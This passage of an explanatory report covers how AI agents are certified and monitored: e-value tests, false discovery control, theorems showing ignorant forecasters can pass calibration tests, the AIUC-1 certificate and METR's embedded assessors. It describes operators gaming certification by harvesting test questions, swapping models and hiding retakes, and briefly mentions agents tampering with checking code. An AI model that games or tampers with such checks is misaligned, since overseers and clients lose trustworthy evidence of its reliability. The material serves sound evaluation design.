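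The test is hard to keep secret when the agent runs on its operator's computers, because the operator can record every question. An operator could send a disposable agent to collect the questions, then use them to prepare the next agent. To prevent this, the certifier has to use each question only once or run the agent on the certifier's own machines.

### Evidence that anyone can check at any time

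Certifiers also need to watch agents after they pass, because an operator can replace the model behind a certified account. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuited to this because their error rates are valid only when the number of observations is fixed in advance. If a certifier checks a guesser's record after each of ten equal batches of calls and passes it the first time it looks good at the 5% level, the guesser has about a 17% chance of passing, and with unlimited checks it is certain to pass eventually.

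E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true, which here is that the agent has no skill. One way to build an e-value is to track the balance of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the agent at fair odds. If the gambler stakes a fifth of the balance on each yes-or-no call, it is multiplied by 1.2 when the agent is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong, like the gentler trust limit described earlier. An agent that is only guessing can't raise the balance on average.

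By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a balance ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A certifier that passes agents once their balance reaches $100 will therefore pass a guesser at most 1% of the time, even if it checks after every call for years. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time typically reaches $100 after about 230 calls.

A certifier can use the same method to decide when to withdraw a certificate. Suppose it certifies that an agent fails at most 1% of its jobs. The gambler now bets against the agent, multiplying the balance by 5 after each failure and by 0.95/0.99 (about 0.96) after each success. If the failure rate is within that limit, the balance doesn't grow on average, so a certifier that withdraws the certificate when the balance reaches $100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so by mistake. If the agent fails 5% of its jobs from the start, the balance typically reaches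 $100 after about 110 jobs.

A long good record delays the alarm, because the gambler will have lost nearly all their money by the time the agent gets worse. If an agent fails 1% of its first 1,000 jobs and 5% after that, the alarm typically comes 700 jobs after the change. The certifier can shorten the delay by giving twelve gamblers a twelfth of a dollar each and having one start betting every month. Their combined balance is still a valid e-value, and a gambler who starts just after the change typically raises the alarm within about 170 jobs.

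E-values also make it easy to correct for hidden selection once the failures are known, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. If 1,024 agents cover every possible sequence of ten calls, and each agent has a separate gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything on every call, the gamblers' average final balance is $1. That average is no evidence of skill.

### False certificates in a stream of entrants

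Capping the false-pass rate limits the share of unfit agents that get certificates. Clients care more about the share of certificates that unfit agents hold. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. Controlling this rate is harder when agents keep arriving, because the certifier must decide about each one without knowing how many will follow.

With e-values, the certifier can use a threshold that depends on the entrants and certificates so far. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10%, it certifies entrant number *t* if the agent's e-value is at least

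10 × *t*(*t* + 1)/(*D* + 1),

where *D* is the number of certificates it has already issued. The first entrant needs an e-value of 20. The tenth needs 1,100 if nobody has passed yet, but only about 183 if five agents have.

To see why this works, suppose entrant *t* is unfit. By the definition of an e-value, its chance of reaching the threshold is at most 0.1 × (*D* + 1)/[*t*(*t* + 1)]. If it does, it holds at most one in *D* + 1 of the certificates. Its expected share of the certificates is therefore at most 0.1/[*t*(*t* + 1)], and these bounds add up to at most 0.1 however many entrants there are.

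This rule holds even when many unfit agents enter, but honest newcomers then need more calls to be certified. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time typically needs about 150 calls as the first entrant. After 10,000 unfit agents have entered and 16 certificates have been issued, the same forecaster would need about 890. The certifier could reduce this burden by using an entry fee or a short entry test to keep out most unfit agents.

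An operator can also exploit the rule by entering many agents that do an easy job well. The hundredth entrant needs an e-value of 101,000 if none of the previous 99 passed, but only 1,010 if they all did. An operator could get 99 simple translation agents certified and then enter a bad trading agent. The certifier should therefore count entrants and passes separately for each kind of work.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

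Retake limits, fresh tests and e-values all rely on unfit agents having a low chance of passing. For an agent that sells probability forecasts, that chance can be close to 100%.

A popular test for forecasters is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test. Their method chooses forecasts partly at random and is almost certain to end up calibrated, whatever the weather does.

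Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how this can happen with a simpler test, which checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The ignorant forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever their forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

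A harder test of the same type would not help. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem affects every test with two properties:

- The test gives a verdict after a fixed number of periods.
- Whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who knows and reports them passes with a high probability, 1 − ε.

For any such test, some forecasting method, usually a randomized one, passes with probability 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes. The forecaster needs to know the test but doesn't need to know anything about the events.

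The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do as well without the announcement when both sides may randomise. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests without a deadline, provided the tester judges only the forecasts actually made. The ignorant forecaster's chance of passing is then lower than with a deadline, but the forecaster can make the difference as small as they like.

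*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example that resembles the stock-tip fraud in reverse. Suppose a tester compares forecasters with a coin-toss benchmark, which gives equal probability to all 1,024 sequences of ten wet or dry days. A forecaster passes if the sequence that occurs was more likely under their forecast than under the benchmark. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and share its probability equally among the other 1,023. They fail only if the excluded sequence occurs, so a single account has a 99.9% chance of passing.

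### Ways to catch the ignorant forecaster

The forecaster in Pomatto's example beats the benchmark by only a tenth of a percent. A certifier could instead require the actual sequence to be 20 times as likely under the forecast as under the benchmark. This ratio is an e-value, so no ignorant method can guarantee more than a 5% chance of passing. The theorems don't rule out this test because it fails some truthful experts, which violates one of their conditions. If the weather really is a coin toss, for example, an expert who forecasts 50% every day will fail. A client loses little by turning that expert away, because the client could have made the same forecasts.

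A certifier can also compare two forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, proved that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, provided one of them does. The test reaches any desired precision within a fixed time, and the tester needs no prior knowledge. But if an operator enters two ignorant agents, winning is not evidence of skill, so the certifier needs to include a rival it already has reason to trust.

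Fortnow and Vohra (2006) point out in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* that the ignorant forecaster may need an unrealistic amount of computing power. In one of their tests, the outcomes spell out a large number and then a list of its possible prime factors. Forecasters fail if the list is correct and they had given it a very low probability. Someone who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events they give less than a 1% chance happen less than 1% of the time. But an ignorant forecaster would have to be able to factor any number to always pass, and many cryptographic systems assume that nobody can do this quickly for large numbers. A more elaborate version of the test requires solving even harder problems.

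Pomatto's own approach is to limit which forecasts are allowed. If the tester knows that the truth belongs to a certain set of theories, an ignorant forecaster may have no strategy that reliably passes the test. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 combinations opens a safe, and the forecaster must name it. Someone who knows the combination always passes, while a guesser has a 1 in 1,000 chance. In general, such a test works when averaging over the possible theories gives a forecast far from every one of them. Here the average gives each combination a 0.1% chance, while each theory gives one combination a 100% chance.

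A tester could also ask for predictions about events that never happen, such as the chance of rain on Thursday if Wednesday had been dry. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test of this kind that no random method can be sure of passing. Human forecasters can't write down a prediction for every possible history, but a certifier could run an AI agent on as many invented histories as it likes. However, Olszewski and Sandroni do not recommend their test with confidence or claim that an ignorant expert would probably fail it.

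Contracts can deter some charlatans when expertise lies in finding things out. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), Whitmeyer and Zhang study a contract that pays an expert to name the least likely outcome and fines them if it occurs. Suppose the payment is $450, the fine is $1,000, and the odds between two outcomes are either 3 to 1 or 1 to 3. A charlatan who considers both sets of odds equally likely expects to lose $50 and refuses. An expert with the same belief can run a $50 pilot study that cuts the risk of the fine from 50% to 37.5%, and expects to gain $25. But an overconfident charlatan will still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

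These theorems are no reason to distrust tests with checkable answers. An agent can't produce a working program or a correct proof by randomising cleverly, because the certifier checks the answer itself, not whether the agent's stated probabilities fit a series of events. These tests have other weaknesses, including lucky guesses, leaked questions and agents that tamper with the checking code. The theorems do matter when an agent reports its own reliability. If it attaches a probability of error to each answer, good calibration alone doesn't show that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

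### What AIUC-1 certifies

The most prominent certificate for AI agents in 2026 is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). BlackLine, a financial software company, announced that it had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in November.

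Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps fix them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, leaked data and unsafe tool use. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another auditor, reports that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts and that the auditor also examines the agent's code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests at least every three months.

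Fixing faults before the test isn't a survivorship attack, because the repairs can make the agent better. The risk comes from repeating the test after the repairs. Schellman's description does not mention a limit on retakes or a duty to publish failed attempts. Companies that pass can display a trustmark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A client can't learn from the trustmark how many attempts came before it.

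The quarterly tests could work like fresh tests if failing them has consequences. Suppose an unfit agent has a 10% chance of passing each round. If one failure ends the certificate, the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of passing four rounds in a row. If the operator gets three tries per round, the chance rises to about one in 185. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises clients to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

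Zeltser's main worry is that the applicant decides which agent to submit, what the test covers and which auditor to hire. BSI, the British standards company, also offers these audits. Applicants could look for a lenient auditor, but they would gain less from this than in a market with many separate tests, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself.

AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC a real incentive to screen for the losses it insures, but not for harm that clients fail to notice or can't claim for.

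### Assessors inside the company

Even a careful certifier can count only the attempts that it or a registry has recorded. Someone working inside the company can look for unrecorded ones. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

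For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR had previously relied more on what companies chose to provide. When it reviewed a risk report from Anthropic, METR saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). An outside reviewer can ask how many versions of a model a company tested, but has to trust the answer.

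An assessor with employee-like access could compare that answer with the company's records. In the test logs, the assessor might find that the company tried 27 versions of a model, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, and see how each scored. The assessor could then publish the number of versions and the spread of their scores without revealing how any of them worked. Outsiders need this information to correct the best score for luck. However, METR's purpose at Anthropic is to assess risks from AI, and the announcement includes no promise to publish such counts.

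Inside assessors also depend on the company's cooperation, and they can miss tests that a contractor or another company ran. They couldn't cover the whole market either, since three blockchains alone had more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026. A marketplace could instead inspect a random sample of operators. If it inspects one operator in 50, and hiding failed attempts is worth $10,000, the penalty has to exceed $490,000 to deter hiding. Few small operators could pay that much, so the marketplace would have to inspect them more often or limit what their agents can earn from a certificate.
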